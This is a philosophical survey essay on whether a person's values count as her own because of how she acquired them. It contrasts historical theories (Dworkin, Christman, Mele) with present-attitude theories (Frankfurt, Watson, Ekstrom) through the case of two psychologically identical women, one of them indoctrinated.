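# Does it matter where a person's values came from? Historical and non-historical conditions on authentic values

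## What it means for a value to be a person's own

In moral and political philosophy, personal autonomy means self-government. A person is autonomous when she directs her life by her own desires and values, rather than by ones that other people or her circumstances have forced on her. Philosophers usually sort the requirements for autonomy into two groups, competency and authenticity (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, 2003). Competency covers self-control, the ability to reason, and freedom from systematic self-deception. Authenticity concerns whether the desires and values a person reasons from are her own. Competency does not guarantee authenticity, since someone can reason flawlessly from a value that in some sense is not hers.

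Some philosophers think a value is a person's own only if she acquired it in the right way. Others think whether it is her own depends only on her present attitudes, or on the attitudes she would have if she were fully informed. The disagreement matters in practice when doctors decide whether to honour a baffling refusal of treatment, and when governments decide how much weight to give to wishes that poverty or propaganda may have shaped.

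A value, here, is a lasting attitude in favour of something. It guides a person's choices, and she treats it as giving her reasons. A preference is narrower, since it only ranks one option over another. Many philosophers in this debate use "desire" for any single attitude in favour of something. A value is authentic if it is the person's own in the sense needed for her to govern herself by it.

### Two women with the same wish

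Suppose Clara and Ines each want to join an enclosed religious community for life. Each would give up her career and most contact with her family. They give the same reasons: prayer is the most important work there is, silence makes it possible, and a promise for life is worth more than one they could take back. Both approve of their wish when they reflect on it and can answer objections to it.

Clara reached this point over eight years of reading, trial stays and arguments with her sister, including a long stretch when she dropped the idea. Ines reached it in four months, while a group kept her short of sleep, cut her off from her friends and drilled her in the reasons until she believed them. Ines remembers none of this, and instead has false memories of eight years of reading and doubt exactly like Clara's.

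Those false memories make the two women's minds alike in every respect, so that the women differ only in how their minds came to be that way. Without the memories, they would have different beliefs about their own pasts, and one could say that the important difference lay in those beliefs. Weimer (2009) discusses such "psychological twins" in *Beyond History* and reports the usual reaction, that only the twin with the ordinary upbringing has her values autonomously. No account based solely on present minds can support that judgment, because the twins' minds are identical.

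A historical condition is a requirement on how a person acquired or kept a value, so two people with identical present minds can differ in whether they meet it. For example, Clara meets the condition "nobody indoctrinated her into it" and Ines does not. A non-historical condition, which some writers call structural, depends only on the person's present mind, or on what that mind would endorse under stated conditions. Two examples are "she approves of her wish on reflection" and "she would still approve of it if she knew exactly what life in the community is like". Because Clara and Ines have identical present minds, they must either both meet such a condition or both fail it.

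Non-historical conditions can still distinguish between people whose lives look the same from outside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* recounts an example from the philosopher Andrea Westlund, who imagines two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate place. Only one of them is ready to take up other people's criticisms and respond to them, even if she ends up unconvinced. Westlund holds that only this woman governs herself. Her readiness is a fact about her present mind, and Clara and Ines are equally ready to answer their own critics.

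Much real indoctrination surely leaves a lasting fault in the person, and a non-historical condition may be enough to catch it. David Shoemaker has suggested that implanted attitudes are closed to critical reflection, and that this is what is wrong with them. On that view, Ines is missing something now. Weimer answers that a manipulator need not close anything off, because he can make the new value so central to his victim's identity that she judges the rest of her life by it and seldom judges it by anything else. Eight years of devotion could do the same to Clara. The theories disagree about cases where indoctrination leaves no fault in the person.

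Ordinary usage of "authentic" does not settle whether authenticity depends on history. Following Lauren Bialystok, Ahlin Marceta points out in *Authenticity in Bioethics* (2019) that a 1950s-style diner is authentic, in one sense of the word, only if it opened in the 1950s. Even an exact replica would not count as authentic in this sense, so it includes a historical condition. But people also call a person authentic when her behaviour fits who she actually is, and that fit might depend only on the present.

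### Three questions about one preference

To ask whether Ines's preference is legitimate, in the sense of deserving weight, is to ask three questions: whether she governs herself by it, whether satisfying it would be good for her, and whether other people, including the state, must respect it.

Suppose that indoctrination rules out self-government. Ines may still flourish in the community, with work she finds absorbing and friends she would not have made elsewhere. Satisfying her wish would then be good for her, although the wish is not her own. John Stuart Mill counted autonomy among the elements of well-being, so a follower of his will say that her life lacks something. But it can still be better for her than any life she could have if someone removed her from the community.

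Clara's wish may instead be entirely her own, and the life may still make her wretched. Marilyn Friedman discusses a more uncomfortable example, a woman who stays with an abusive husband because she cares most deeply about her religion's norms of marriage. Friedman counts this preference as autonomous, though less so than the preferences of a woman who rejects such norms, and she warns that choices made under coercion are less likely to reflect what a person really cares about. Calling the woman's preference autonomous does not imply that staying is good for her.

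Whether a person's choice deserves respect is a separate question from whether it is autonomous or authentic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone whose ability to make independent choices is badly limited by outside pressure, but who can still weigh her options. Overruling her for her own good shows her less respect than letting her make her own mistakes, and something is lost even if overruling her is justified in the end. On this view, Ines could have a claim to enter the community even if her wish to do so is inauthentic. A person can also lack such a claim when her value is fully authentic. Lucas Swaine observes that, on most accounts, autonomy is compatible with heinous acts, and a taste for cruelty can be thoroughly a person's own without anyone having a duty to accommodate it.

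The word "autonomy" makes these questions easy to confuse. Joel Feinberg identified at least four meanings: the capacity to govern oneself, the actual condition of doing so, a personal ideal, and a set of rights that express a person's sovereignty over herself. Ines plainly has the capacity and plausibly has the rights, but it is disputed whether she actually governs herself.

Some theorists deliberately link self-government and respect. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin, whose work in the 1970s began the modern debate, wanted to identify the decisions worth protecting from paternalism, and thought these were the decisions rooted in a person's own values. On this view, a decision must be authentic to earn protection. The view needs an argument, and it becomes harder to defend as the standard for authenticity rises. Christman's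 *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* raises the same problem for states. If political institutions are legitimate only when citizens know themselves well and endorse their values on reflection, most citizens don't meet the standard, and so the institutions aren't legitimate. A demanding historical condition is therefore easier to accept as part of an account of self-government than as a requirement for having one's wishes count.

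### Authentic values and correct ones

A value can be authentic and still be mistaken. If prayer achieves nothing, Clara has built her life on an error, but the value is still her own. If prayer really is the most important work there is, Ines's captors used foul means to bring her to the truth, but being true would not make the value her own. Theorists call this the difference between self-rule and right-rule. Keeping the two apart protects people from interference, because if only correct values counted as a person's own, anyone who overrode her mistaken choices could claim not to be overriding *her*.

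Some philosophers nevertheless think that the debate gives authenticity too central a role. Knutzen (2020), in *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy*, treats it as secondary and bases autonomy on the capacity to recognise and pursue what genuinely matters. Susan Wolf's example of JoJo supports a view of this type. JoJo, the son of a sadistic tyrant, grows up admiring his father and adopts his values completely. Although JoJo endorses his desires, Wolf denies that he is free, because his upbringing has destroyed his ability to tell right from wrong.

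Wolf requires an ability, and a person who has it can still use it badly and value the wrong things, so her condition does not turn self-rule into right-rule. The condition is also non-historical, although the story of JoJo's childhood makes it look historical. The fault she finds in JoJo is an incapacity he has now, and a man with the same mind and a gentle father would have it too. Clara and Ines have the same abilities, so they would again receive the same verdict.

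A related distinction is between procedural and substantive theories of autonomy. Procedural theories judge a person's autonomy by how she forms, examines or holds her attitudes, whatever she values. Substantive theories also restrict what those attitudes can be. On the strongest of them, nobody can autonomously prefer slavery or subservience. Weaker versions allow any preference but require a moral attitude towards oneself, such as self-respect. Ahlin Marceta illustrates the disagreement with a woman who reflects on whether to leave an abusive partner and decides to stay. A proceduralist examines how she reached the decision and how independent she was, and may conclude that it was autonomous. A substantivist also considers what she decided, and may conclude that a choice so damaging to her was not autonomous.

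Secluded lives illustrate this disagreement. Uma Narayan describes the Sufi Pirzadi women of India, who live largely in seclusion at home and veil in public. They acknowledge that the practice limits their education and movement and makes them dependent on men, but they also value the modesty and standing it gives them. Narayan objects to treating such women as dupes, and she would count a choice as autonomous if a normal adult made it without serious impairment or outright coercion. Marina Oshana, by contrast, requires that a person actually have power over the important matters in her life. This condition concerns the person's present circumstances rather than her history or state of mind. Clara and Ines may both fail it once they live under a superior's orders.

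The two women want the same thing, so a limit on what people may want applies to both or to neither. Procedural theories can be historical or non-historical, even though "procedural" suggests a process in time. Frankfurt's procedural theory concerns only the present arrangement of a person's desires. Walsh (2023), in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, gives a procedural account that follows a choice over time. On her account, a person may autonomously submit to someone else today if she showed enough competence and gave her authorisation when the arrangement began, or does so as it continues.

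### Three families of theory

In *The impossibility of reliably determining the authenticity of desires*, Ahlin (2017), who now publishes as Ahlin Marceta, classifies theories more finely, by what they take authenticity to depend on. He developed this classification to argue that no theory of authenticity gives doctors a usable test, but it is helpful whether or not that argument succeeds.

In sanctionist theories, whether a desire is a person's own depends on her attitude to it. In Frankfurt's theory, the standard example, a desire is hers if she identifies with it on reflection. Clara and Ines both identify with their wishes, so both wishes are authentic on this view. The condition is non-historical because it doesn't depend on how a person came to have the desire.

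According to originist theories, whether a desire is a person's own depends on where it came from. Hyun (1999), in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, defines authentic values as ones with a causal history free of coercion and manipulation. Hyun argues that higher-level approval doesn't guarantee authenticity, since indoctrination may have produced the approval too. This is a historical condition, and it gives different verdicts on Clara and Ines. Weimer (2014), in *Autonomy and History*, says autonomy theorists commonly hold that a desire needs the right sort of history.

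In coherentist theories, a desire's authenticity depends on how well it fits with the person's other desires. Ahlin gives the example of Anna, a ballet dancer who loves dancing more than anything but refuses a minor operation that would save her from the risk of losing her leg. She shows no sign of illness or pressure, but her refusal doesn't fit with her love of dancing. If a desire has to fit with the person's other present desires, the condition is non-historical, and Clara's wish and Ines's fit equally well.

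Ahlin allows that a theory can belong to more than one family, and several do. One way to combine families is to require both a condition on the past and a condition on the present. Weimer discusses a case of Alfred Mele's that gives a reason to require both. Alice, an addiction specialist, decides after careful thought to make herself dependent on heroin so that she can study the experience from within. Later she judges the experiment too dangerous and tries to get rid of the craving, but she cannot. Although her desire came from her own careful decision, she no longer governs herself in having it. Mele concludes that a good history is not enough and that present control also matters.

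John Christman combines past and present in a single test. In his later work, a desire is authentic if the person would not feel alienated from it, in judgment or emotion, if she reflected on the process that actually produced it. Niklas Juth's similar test is whether she would be inclined to approve of having the desire if she learned why she has it. *Autonomous by default* (Quante 2012) describes Christman's project as adding a historical component to the theories of Frankfurt and Dworkin.

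In this test, Clara reflects on her eight years and Ines on her four months. Ines might well recoil, in which case the test separates them. But if her captors had also taught her that God may use any means to call a soul, she would give thanks for those months even after learning the truth about them. Clara, whose mind is the same, would respond the same way if that history were hers. Weimer suspects that this kind of test will struggle with psychological twins, because Ines responds to the facts of her history with the mind that the indoctrination produced.

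## The case for judging values by present attitudes

### Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires

Harry Frankfurt's account starts from the difference between what a person wants and what she wants to want. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), a first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as pray or smoke. A second-order desire is a desire about a first-order one, such as a lapsed believer's desire to want to pray. Sider, in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, defines the two other terms the account needs. A person's will is the desire that actually produces her action, and a second-order volition is her desire that a particular desire be her will.

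Some second-order desires are not volitions. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, recounts Frankfurt's example of a man who is curious about addiction and wants to feel a craving for heroin, but doesn't want the craving to make him take any.

Frankfurt then compares three addicts. The unwilling addict craves the drug but also wants to refrain, and he wants to act on the desire to refrain. When the craving moves him anyway, he can say that it is "a force other than his own" (Frankfurt 1971, quoted in Rostbøll). The wanton addict has no second-order volitions, so he does not care which of his desires moves him. The willing addict is glad of his craving and would try to revive it if it faded. Frankfurt denies that this addict's will is free, because the craving would move him whether he liked it or not. But Frankfurt holds that he takes the drug freely, and that by wanting the craving to be effective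 "he has made his will his own" (quoted in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare).

On Frankfurt's view, the willing addict owns a desire that he cannot control, even if a careless doctor or a malicious friend got him addicted. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Frankfurt's general position that the cause of a desire doesn't matter, only whether a person identifies with it, or takes it as her own.

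Frankfurt later made the account even less dependent on history. In 1971 he wrote that a person who lacks free will may feel the lack when she realises that her will matches her second-order volitions only by "a happy chance" (passage reproduced in course notes from Pomona College). Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, allows that blind chance could produce the harmony that constitutes a free will. On this later account, a person's will is free when the desire that moves her is the one she wants to move her, regardless of how she came to be in that state.

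### The regress of endorsement

Watson objects to the hierarchical theory because second-order volitions are themselves only desires. Suppose Clara wants both her religious wish and her love for her sister to move her, but cannot act on both. Her second-order volitions now conflict just as her first-order desires did. If a third-order desire must settle the matter, something must settle conflicts at the third order too, and so on without end. If the second-order volition needs no further approval, its authority comes from something other than its place in the hierarchy, and the theory leaves that out.

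Frankfurt recognized the danger of an endless regress of higher-order desires in 1971. He answered that a person can commit herself decisively to a first-order desire, and that this commitment then "resounds" through all the higher orders, leaving no further question about what she wants at those orders. Watson calls this arbitrary because it amounts to refusing to consider desires of a still higher order.

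In a later essay, *Identification and Wholeheartedness*, Frankfurt compared the decision to checking a sum. Someone who has added up a column of figures can always add it up again, but at some point she settles on an answer and decides that she doesn't need to check further. She may be wrong, but she has a reason for stopping. Frankfurt holds that a commitment is decisive in the same way when a person makes it without reservation and sees no reason to go on deliberating. She is then wholehearted. Clara would be wholehearted if, after weighing her sister's claims, she had no remaining reservations about being moved by the religious wish.

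The comparison with checking a sum shows why stopping need not be arbitrary, but it is imperfect because a sum has a right answer that checking can find. On Frankfurt's view, there is no similar fact about what Clara should care about, because things are important to a person only through what she already cares about. Her decision to stop can express what she cares about, but she can't justify it by saying that she has probably found the correct answer.

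Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, lists satisfaction as another of Frankfurt's answers to the regress, and doubts how far the answers succeed. In *The Faintest Passion* (1992), Frankfurt described satisfaction as the absence of any inclination to change one's state of mind. Because satisfaction is an absence, it is not a further attitude that needs approval from a higher-order one. But exhaustion or a sedative can also remove the inclination to change, so Frankfurt required satisfaction to follow from the person's appreciation of her own condition. That requirement comes close to a condition on how the satisfaction arose, though he could treat it as a condition on what sustains the satisfaction now.

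Other critics think wholeheartedness is too strict a requirement. Edwina Barvosa-Carter argues that people of mixed race may inherit conflicting traditions, which makes ambivalence unavoidable in many of their decisions. Marina Oshana makes a similar point about living in a racist society. A woman who is drawn to two traditions and cannot give up either without loss does not seem to be governing herself badly. If she owns both commitments, ownership does not require inner unity.

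### Letting a person's judgment speak for her

Watson replaces the division between levels of desire with a division between desiring something and valuing it. A squash player suffering a humiliating defeat may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. He sees nothing good in doing so, not even a small benefit that other considerations outweigh.

Persistent desires can be foreign to a person in the same way. Watson imagines one man who thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil, and another who chooses celibacy as the most fulfilling life for him. Both may have strong sexual desires, but only the second sees any value in satisfying them and so thinks he loses something by abstaining.

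For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends she would put forward, in a cool and honest moment, as defining a good and defensible life. Together with her factual beliefs, they yield her judgments about what to do, all things considered. Her motivational system is whatever actually moves her to act. She is free to the extent that she can act on her values, and she acts unfreely when her own motivation gets in the way of what she most values.

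This view stays non-historical even where Watson discusses upbringing. He describes a woman who was raised to think that divorce is always wrong and who remains averse to it even though she sees no justification for continuing her marriage. Her aversion rests on acculturation alone, and it is not one of her values because her current judgment does not support it. If another woman had the same upbringing but could, on reflection, defend lifelong marriage as part of a good life, her opposition to divorce would express a value.

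Watson also reverses Frankfurt's order of explanation. People usually ask which course of action is most worth pursuing before they ask which of their desires should move them. Clara first concludes that a life of prayer is worth living, and for the same reasons she then wants her desire for that life to move her to act. Her second-order volition follows from her judgment, which needs no third-order desire to support it.

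Watson argues that a person can reject some of her principles only from the standpoint of others that she keeps. If she rejected them all at once, she would have no standpoint from which to reject anything, and would lose her identity as an agent. This gives Clara a better reason to stop seeking further endorsement of her judgment than simply deciding to stop, because she can still question any particular value she holds.

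Watson's theory is weak where it assumes that a person's judgments of worth always represent her own standpoint. Other lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare report Frankfurt's reply that someone can identify with a desire without approving of it, or while thinking it trivial. In an example from the 2005 lectures, parents may love a child who they recognise has no particular merit, and the child becomes valuable to them because they love him. A father who thought his devotion to such a child excessive might still refuse to disown that devotion. Watson's theory has trouble explaining why the devotion is his own. Frankfurt's theory can explain it, because a person may consent to her motives even "in weary resignation", which is much less than endorsement (approval on reflection).

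### Coherence without a top level

Marilyn Friedman objects that the hierarchical picture assumes an uncaused "true self" at the top. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to her an alternative in which a person integrates her desires of different orders, and no level has authority over the others. Suppose a woman believes that wives should stay at home but also has a persistent wish for a career. On a hierarchical view, she judges the wish by the principle, whereas on an integration view, the wish's persistence may equally be a reason to revise the principle.

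Laura Ekstrom offered a fuller coherence theory in 1993. She starts from a person's character, which she defines as what the person accepts as true together with the desires she has formed in trying to work out what is good. A desire fits with the rest only if the person can defend it against competing desires by appealing to her other convictions. Ekstrom thinks attitudes that fit together this way belong to the core of the self because they tend to last and a person can act on them without inner reservation. Evanston (2023), in *Perpetual Openness*, groups Frankfurt's wholeheartedness with Ekstrom's theory because it also depends on harmony among a person's attitudes.

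On a coherence account, each attitude gets its standing from its relations to the person's other attitudes, so the regress stops without a final endorsement. Clara's belief in prayer, for example, supports her wish for silence, and her experience of silence on trial stays supports her belief in prayer. The account also explains how a person can correct a commitment she has held wholeheartedly, since new experience may make it fit badly with everything else she cares about.

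But attitudes that support one another might only be orderly, and a further argument is needed to show that they are the person's own. Ekstrom's appeal to durability is only part of that argument, because a person's own enthusiasm can pass quickly and an unwelcome attitude can last for decades. Her stronger point is that a person can defend attitudes that fit with the rest of what she believes. If Clara can defend her wish in this way, anyone who calls it foreign to her has to identify a self, apart from those beliefs and concerns, to which it could be foreign.

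### Why leave history out?

Frankfurt thinks a person becomes responsible for her character by taking responsibility for it, whatever produced it. He rejects Aristotle's view that people are partly responsible for their characters because their own voluntary acts helped to form them. In Frankfurt's view, responsibility depends on "our current effort to define and to manage ourselves", not on how we reached our present situation.

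The strongest argument for this position is that every value, traced back far enough, comes from influences its owner did not control. Nobody chooses her temperament, her parents or her first language, and the standards by which a child first assesses her wishes come from the same sources. When she later revises those standards, she uses abilities and concerns she already has. If owning a value required control over its origin, nobody would own any. Yet people plainly do own some of their values, and there is a real difference between a devotion and a hated craving. Ownership must therefore depend on something else, and a person who has a value, understands it and stands behind it owns it fully.

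Controlling how a desire began is not enough to make it one's own either, as Mele showed with the case of Alice, who induced a craving for heroin in herself. Frankfurt's account explains that the craving is no longer hers because she has renounced it and tries to keep it from affecting what she does. She is still responsible for causing the craving, but not for its continued presence.

This argument defeats the demand that people create themselves, which few historical theorists should want to defend. It does not defeat the more modest condition that a person not have been indoctrinated, which she can meet without having controlled her own origins. Clara, for example, did not choose the influences that made her receptive to religion, but nobody kept her short of sleep and drilled her. To rule out the modest condition too, Frankfurt must claim that a manipulator's influence undermines a person's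 ownership of her values no more than ordinary causes do.

In a reply to John Martin Fischer in *Contours of Agency* (2002), a volume of essays on his own work, Harry Frankfurt considered a manipulator who gives someone an entire new character, rather than a few stray thoughts and feelings. He held that the manipulated person is morally responsible for the choices the new character leads to. He argued that circumstances beyond our control shape all of us, and that it does not matter whether the causes are natural forces or another person's designs. In an earlier paper, he had made an exception for a victim whom someone controls from moment to moment like a puppet, because such a life has too little continuity of its own to be the life of a person.

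In *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation, and Blame*, Matthew Talbert similarly argues that how someone acquired her values is largely irrelevant to whether she is responsible for acting on them. He holds that her responsibility depends instead on whether her actions can express the objectionable attitudes that make blame appropriate in ordinary cases. Someone made cruel by a manipulator, for example, may still treat her victims with real contempt.

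This is a reasonable account of blame, but it does not settle whether the manipulated person governs herself. Her victims can resent her contempt without first asking where it came from. Self-government, however, contrasts with government by somebody else, so it is less obvious that the manipulator's role is irrelevant to it. Frankfurt links responsibility to autonomy because he thinks that taking responsibility for an attitude makes it an authentic expression of oneself. A critic who separates the two can accept his reply to Fischer and still deny that the manipulated person's values are her own.

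### When someone implants the endorsement

Hyun's point that indoctrination may also produce a person's approval of her desires is a problem for all of these theories. Suppose a hypnotist gives a woman a craving for a life of seclusion and changes nothing else. She will resist the craving, see nothing good in it, or find that it clashes with her other concerns. Every theory in this section then gives grounds for denying that the craving is hers. If he also gives her a second-order volition in favour of the craving, Frankfurt's original account no longer does. The craving may still fail the tests of wholeheartedness and coherence, because her other attitudes conflict with it, and Watson's test, because she may be unable to defend the life she craves.

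If the hypnotist also adjusts her judgments and removes the resistance, she passes every test, and her claim to own the resulting values gets stronger the more of her mind he changes. Ines is in this position. Asking what Ines would endorse with full information doesn't help if her captors shaped the standards she would use to assess that information.

Watson is right that nobody can step outside her whole standpoint, and this explains why Ines's judgments need no higher approval to be the ones she acts from. But it doesn't answer the worry that her captors installed that standpoint. The appeals to wholeheartedness and coherence have the same limit. They describe what it is for attitudes to represent where a person stands, while the critic objects to how those attitudes came to have that role.

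A defender could say that such thorough interference replaces the person, so that the new values belong to someone new and the wrong was done to her predecessor. That may be right for a victim who loses her entire character overnight. It's not plausible for Ines, who keeps her sense of humour, her affection for her family and most of her memories, and whose friends would say that something had happened to *her*.

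Talbert offers a more promising diagnosis. He accepts that manipulators clearly wrong their victims, but denies that this normally bears on the victims' responsibility. A defender of present attitudes could similarly argue that people who deny that Ines's wish is her own are mistaking their objection to her captors' conduct for a defect in the wish. The defender would have to show that they are making this mistake. Pointing out that somebody wronged her is not enough, because the wrong may have been giving her a value that was not her own.

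Frankfurt's remaining reply is to accept the result and say that Ines now owns her wish as fully as Clara does. This is consistent, and it spares him from explaining why ordinary upbringing is harmless when indoctrination is not. But it is incomplete as an argument against historical conditions. He claims that the source of a character is irrelevant because everyone's character has sources beyond her control. Since that is true of both Clara and Ines, it doesn't answer the critic, who is asking about a difference between them.

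The critic must also avoid setting too strict a condition. Evanston distinguishes governing *from* the self, which means acting on the values one already has, from governing *the* self, which means deciding what one's values will be. She argues that even the things a person "really" wants are simply given to her, so acting on them cannot be the fullest kind of autonomy. Clara fails that standard too, because she never chose to be someone drawn to silence and prayer. To separate her from Ines on historical grounds, the critic must therefore object to something in Ines's four months without requiring that either woman chose the self she started with.

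## The case for judging values by how they were acquired

### Dworkin's procedural independence

Gerald Dworkin built an objection of this kind into his definition of autonomy. Christman's 1988 survey, *Constructing the Inner Citadel*, quotes the "full formula" Dworkin published in 1981. To be autonomous, a person must identify with her desires, goals and values, much as in Frankfurt's theory. She also must not have been influenced in a way that makes the process of identification "in some way alien" to her. Dworkin called this second requirement procedural independence.

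This account considers history because approval can feel the same whatever produced it. Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, describes a wife who sincerely devotes her life to her husband's comfort. She is content, but nobody ever made her aware that she could live differently. She meets the first requirement because she approves of her desire, but we can see that she fails the second only by looking at how she came to approve of it.

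Vice interprets procedural independence as ruling out certain influences, such as force, deception and brainwashing. A family or a church can shape someone's values without violating that condition.

Dworkin wanted to separate influences that subvert people's powers of reflection from influences that improve them. Reath (1998), in *Autonomy, ethical*, says that any theory like Dworkin's must draw this distinction, which is hard to do. A catechism class and a four-month drill both change how a person reflects. Perhaps only the drill subverts her reflection, but a theory must justify that judgment without assuming that the resulting values are not hers.

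Irving Thalberg objected that the requirement also revives the regress, because a person's act of identification would itself have to be autonomous. Christman thought the way to avoid this was to set a condition on how the person reflects, instead of requiring another layer of approval.

In 1988 Dworkin replaced actual identification with the capacity to ask whether one identifies with one's reasons for acting, arguing that brainwashing attacks this capacity. Vice points out that his new statement leaves out procedural independence, and that a person could have the capacity all her life without using it. The change also makes Ines harder to exclude, because once she has slept and left the drill behind, she can ask the question as well as Clara can.

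### Christman's conditions of 1991

In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), John Christman shifted attention from the desire to the process that produced it. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his three conditions. A person is autonomous relative to a desire if:

1. she did not resist its development when she attended to that process, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it;
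2. her lack of resistance did not arise, or would not have arisen, under the influence of factors that inhibit self-reflection;
3. the self-reflection involved is minimally rational and free of self-deception.

Clara, who wishes to join the community, noticed during her trial stays that she was growing fonder of silence, and she went back for more. This suggests that she did not resist the process, but she also dropped the idea of joining for a long time. If she did so because she doubted that the life would suit her, she was questioning the desire, and she still meets the first condition. If she had come to distrust what the stays were doing to her, she was resisting the process, and her later return to the idea would matter only if she had stopped objecting to the process by then.

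The first condition also covers changes that Clara never noticed. If her taste for solitude grew this way, the condition depends on how she would have reacted at the time if she had noticed.

The second condition concerns why she did not resist. Clara had enough sleep and her sister argued the other side, so neither exhaustion nor one-sided persuasion explains it. Under the third, her beliefs must contain no obvious contradictions, and her preferences must be transitive: if she prefers the convent to teaching and teaching to medicine, she must prefer the convent to medicine. She also must not be telling herself that she wants to pray when she really wants to escape a broken engagement. Christman adds that she must be able to recognize her motives by reflecting under normal conditions. If she can do so only with therapy, she is not autonomous without it.

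Ines may not have resisted either, but exhaustion and isolation explain why, so she fails the second condition. Her false memories don't help her, because the condition concerns what happened during the four months. Christman's conditions distinguish between two women whose present minds are identical, without requiring either to have chosen her starting point.

Christman left the content of a person's reflection up to her. He rejected a requirement that her desires be objectively reasonable, because it would detach autonomy from the judgments she actually makes. He also rejected a fixed list of forbidden processes, arguing that somebody could autonomously want to form her choices through any process on the list. For instance, a woman who hires a hypnotist to cure her fear of flying is still governing herself.

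### Mele's objections

Alfred Mele replied that these conditions consider only how a desire developed. Alice, the addiction specialist who set out to make herself dependent on heroin, meets all of them. She did not resist the growth of her craving, because she had decided after careful reflection to produce it. As Weimer explains, the craving therefore remains autonomous on Christman's original model for as long as it lasts, even after she has renounced it.

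Christman conceded in correspondence that a person must also be minimally rational now. This addresses the case of someone who formed a desire sensibly but has since lost the ability to reason. It doesn't seem to address the case of Alice, who has judged her situation correctly and lacks only the power to act on that judgment.

Mele proposed a condition on a person's present state to deal with Alice's case. A person autonomously possesses a desire over some period only if she can shed it during that period or does not rationally judge it best to shed it. Alice does not meet this condition because she judges it best to shed her craving but cannot.

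Mele also doubts that conflict among desires is enough to threaten autonomy. He imagines a sprinter at the starting line. Spectators have played pranks before, so she has decided to ignore all shouts unless she sees something in her path. A shout gives her a weak, passing desire not to run, but she runs anyway. Mele thinks this conflict doesn't reduce her autonomy. She might be less autonomous if she judged it best not to run but could not control her desire to start.

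In his reply, *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), Christman agreed that he had focused too narrowly on desires, because people can also govern themselves, or fail to, with respect to their values and character traits.

### Christman's later test

In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), Christman replaced his earlier conditions with a new set, which Quante quotes in full. They apply to a person's basic values and commitments. Two concern competence. The person must be able to form effective intentions to act on the value, and she must have the general capacity to reflect critically on it. The other three describe a hypothetical test. If she reflected on the value at length, in a variety of conditions, and in light of an adequate description of how she came to have it, she must not feel and judge that she could no longer keep it as part of an acceptable story of her life. The reflection must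 also be free of distortion.

Christman uses the term "alienation" for the reaction that would disqualify a value. He preferred a test of alienation to Frankfurt's test of identification because "identifying" with a trait is ambiguous. If it means only acknowledging that one has the trait, an addict can identify with a craving that controls him. If it means approving of the trait, Christman objected in his earlier survey, "I would have to be perfect (in my own eyes)" to be autonomous. Clara passes the alienation test even if she suspects that vanity first drew her to the religious habit, because she can regret this and still keep her vocation as part of her life's story.

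The revision moves the reflection from the time when the value developed to the present. Weimer classifies the revised theory as counterfactual and sensitive to history, but not as historical. It still counts as historical in the sense used here, because two people with identical minds but different pasts could react differently when reflecting on those pasts.

This move is open to an objection that Christman himself raised in 1991 against Robert Young. Young had proposed that a person is autonomous if she still identifies with a desire after learning how socialisation produced it. Christman replied that severe enough conditioning could also control her response to what she learned. This would apply to Ines if her captors taught her that God may use any means to call a soul. To exclude her, Christman has to say that the belief about God distorts her reflection. But Clara could hold the same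 belief without any distortion. To tell the two women apart, he would need a test of whether the belief is each woman's own, which is the question he started with.

Another objection, from Quante, is that Christman's test does not settle how deep alienation must be. Alienation can mean a mild rejection of a trait or a rejection so deep that the person cannot function. If mild alienation destroys autonomy, the test is about as demanding as the one Christman rejected. If only deep alienation does, the test is too permissive. It is also unclear whose standards apply in the imagined reflection. The person's own standards may contain the fault the test is supposed to detect, but general standards would ignore her biography.

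Quante adds that a person who condemns one of her own traits is governing herself. On his view, her rejection of the trait threatens her autonomy only when its effects damage her capacity to act. This seems right about ordinary self-criticism, since a woman who dislikes her ambition, and says so, may be governing herself better than one who has never thought about hers.

Quante proposes that people are autonomous by default. Others should presume that an adult governs herself, and examine whether she does only when they have sufficient reason for doubt. Quante doubts that anyone could list every possible ground for doubt, so he gives up looking for necessary and sufficient conditions. Clara therefore doesn't have to prove that she is autonomous, but evidence of the four-month drill gives others a reason to examine Ines's case. The proposal still needs an explanation of why the drill defeats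 the presumption, and a historical condition is one possible explanation.

### Bypassing and values that a person cannot shed

Mele set out his own theory in *Autonomous Agents* (1995). He motivated it with a case about two philosophers, Ann and Beth, whom brainwashing has made alike. Weimer reports its central claim, that a person possesses a value autonomously only if she possesses it authentically, and that she does not possess it authentically if she is compelled to have it. Mele uses "compelled" in a technical sense. A person is compelled to have a value if:

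- she acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life; and
- as a result of the bypassing, she is practically unable to shed it.

The relevant capacities, which may be fairly modest, include a person's ability to assess and revise her values rationally and to identify with values on the basis of informed reflection. She is practically unable to shed a value if her psychology prevents her from creating the conditions in which she could shed it and those conditions won't arise in some other way.

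Mele adds two exceptions. The first is for people who arrange the bypassing themselves, such as the woman who hires the hypnotist. The second is for people who have, or once had, other attitudes that would support identifying with the new value. If a stranger secretly replaces a woman's dread of solitude with a love of silence, her lifelong admiration for the contemplative life may keep that love from counting as compelled. The supporting attitudes must not themselves be unsheddable products of bypassing that the person did not arrange. Otherwise, a manipulator could satisfy the exception by implanting the supporting attitudes along with the value.

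This is a negative condition, because it rules out certain histories without requiring any particular one. Clara did not need eight years of study to meet it. She could have fallen in love with the life in an afternoon, as long as nothing bypassed her capacities. Mele can therefore object to brainwashing without describing an ideal upbringing.

Ines is a less clear case of bypassing than she first appears, because her captors gave her reasons and she considered them, though on very little sleep. The captors may not have bypassed her powers of assessment if that means avoiding them altogether, but they did if it includes disabling those powers first and then supplying the reasons. The second reading fits the purpose of the condition better, but it needs a threshold for how much impairment counts, because people also reach lasting convictions at the end of all-night arguments with friends.

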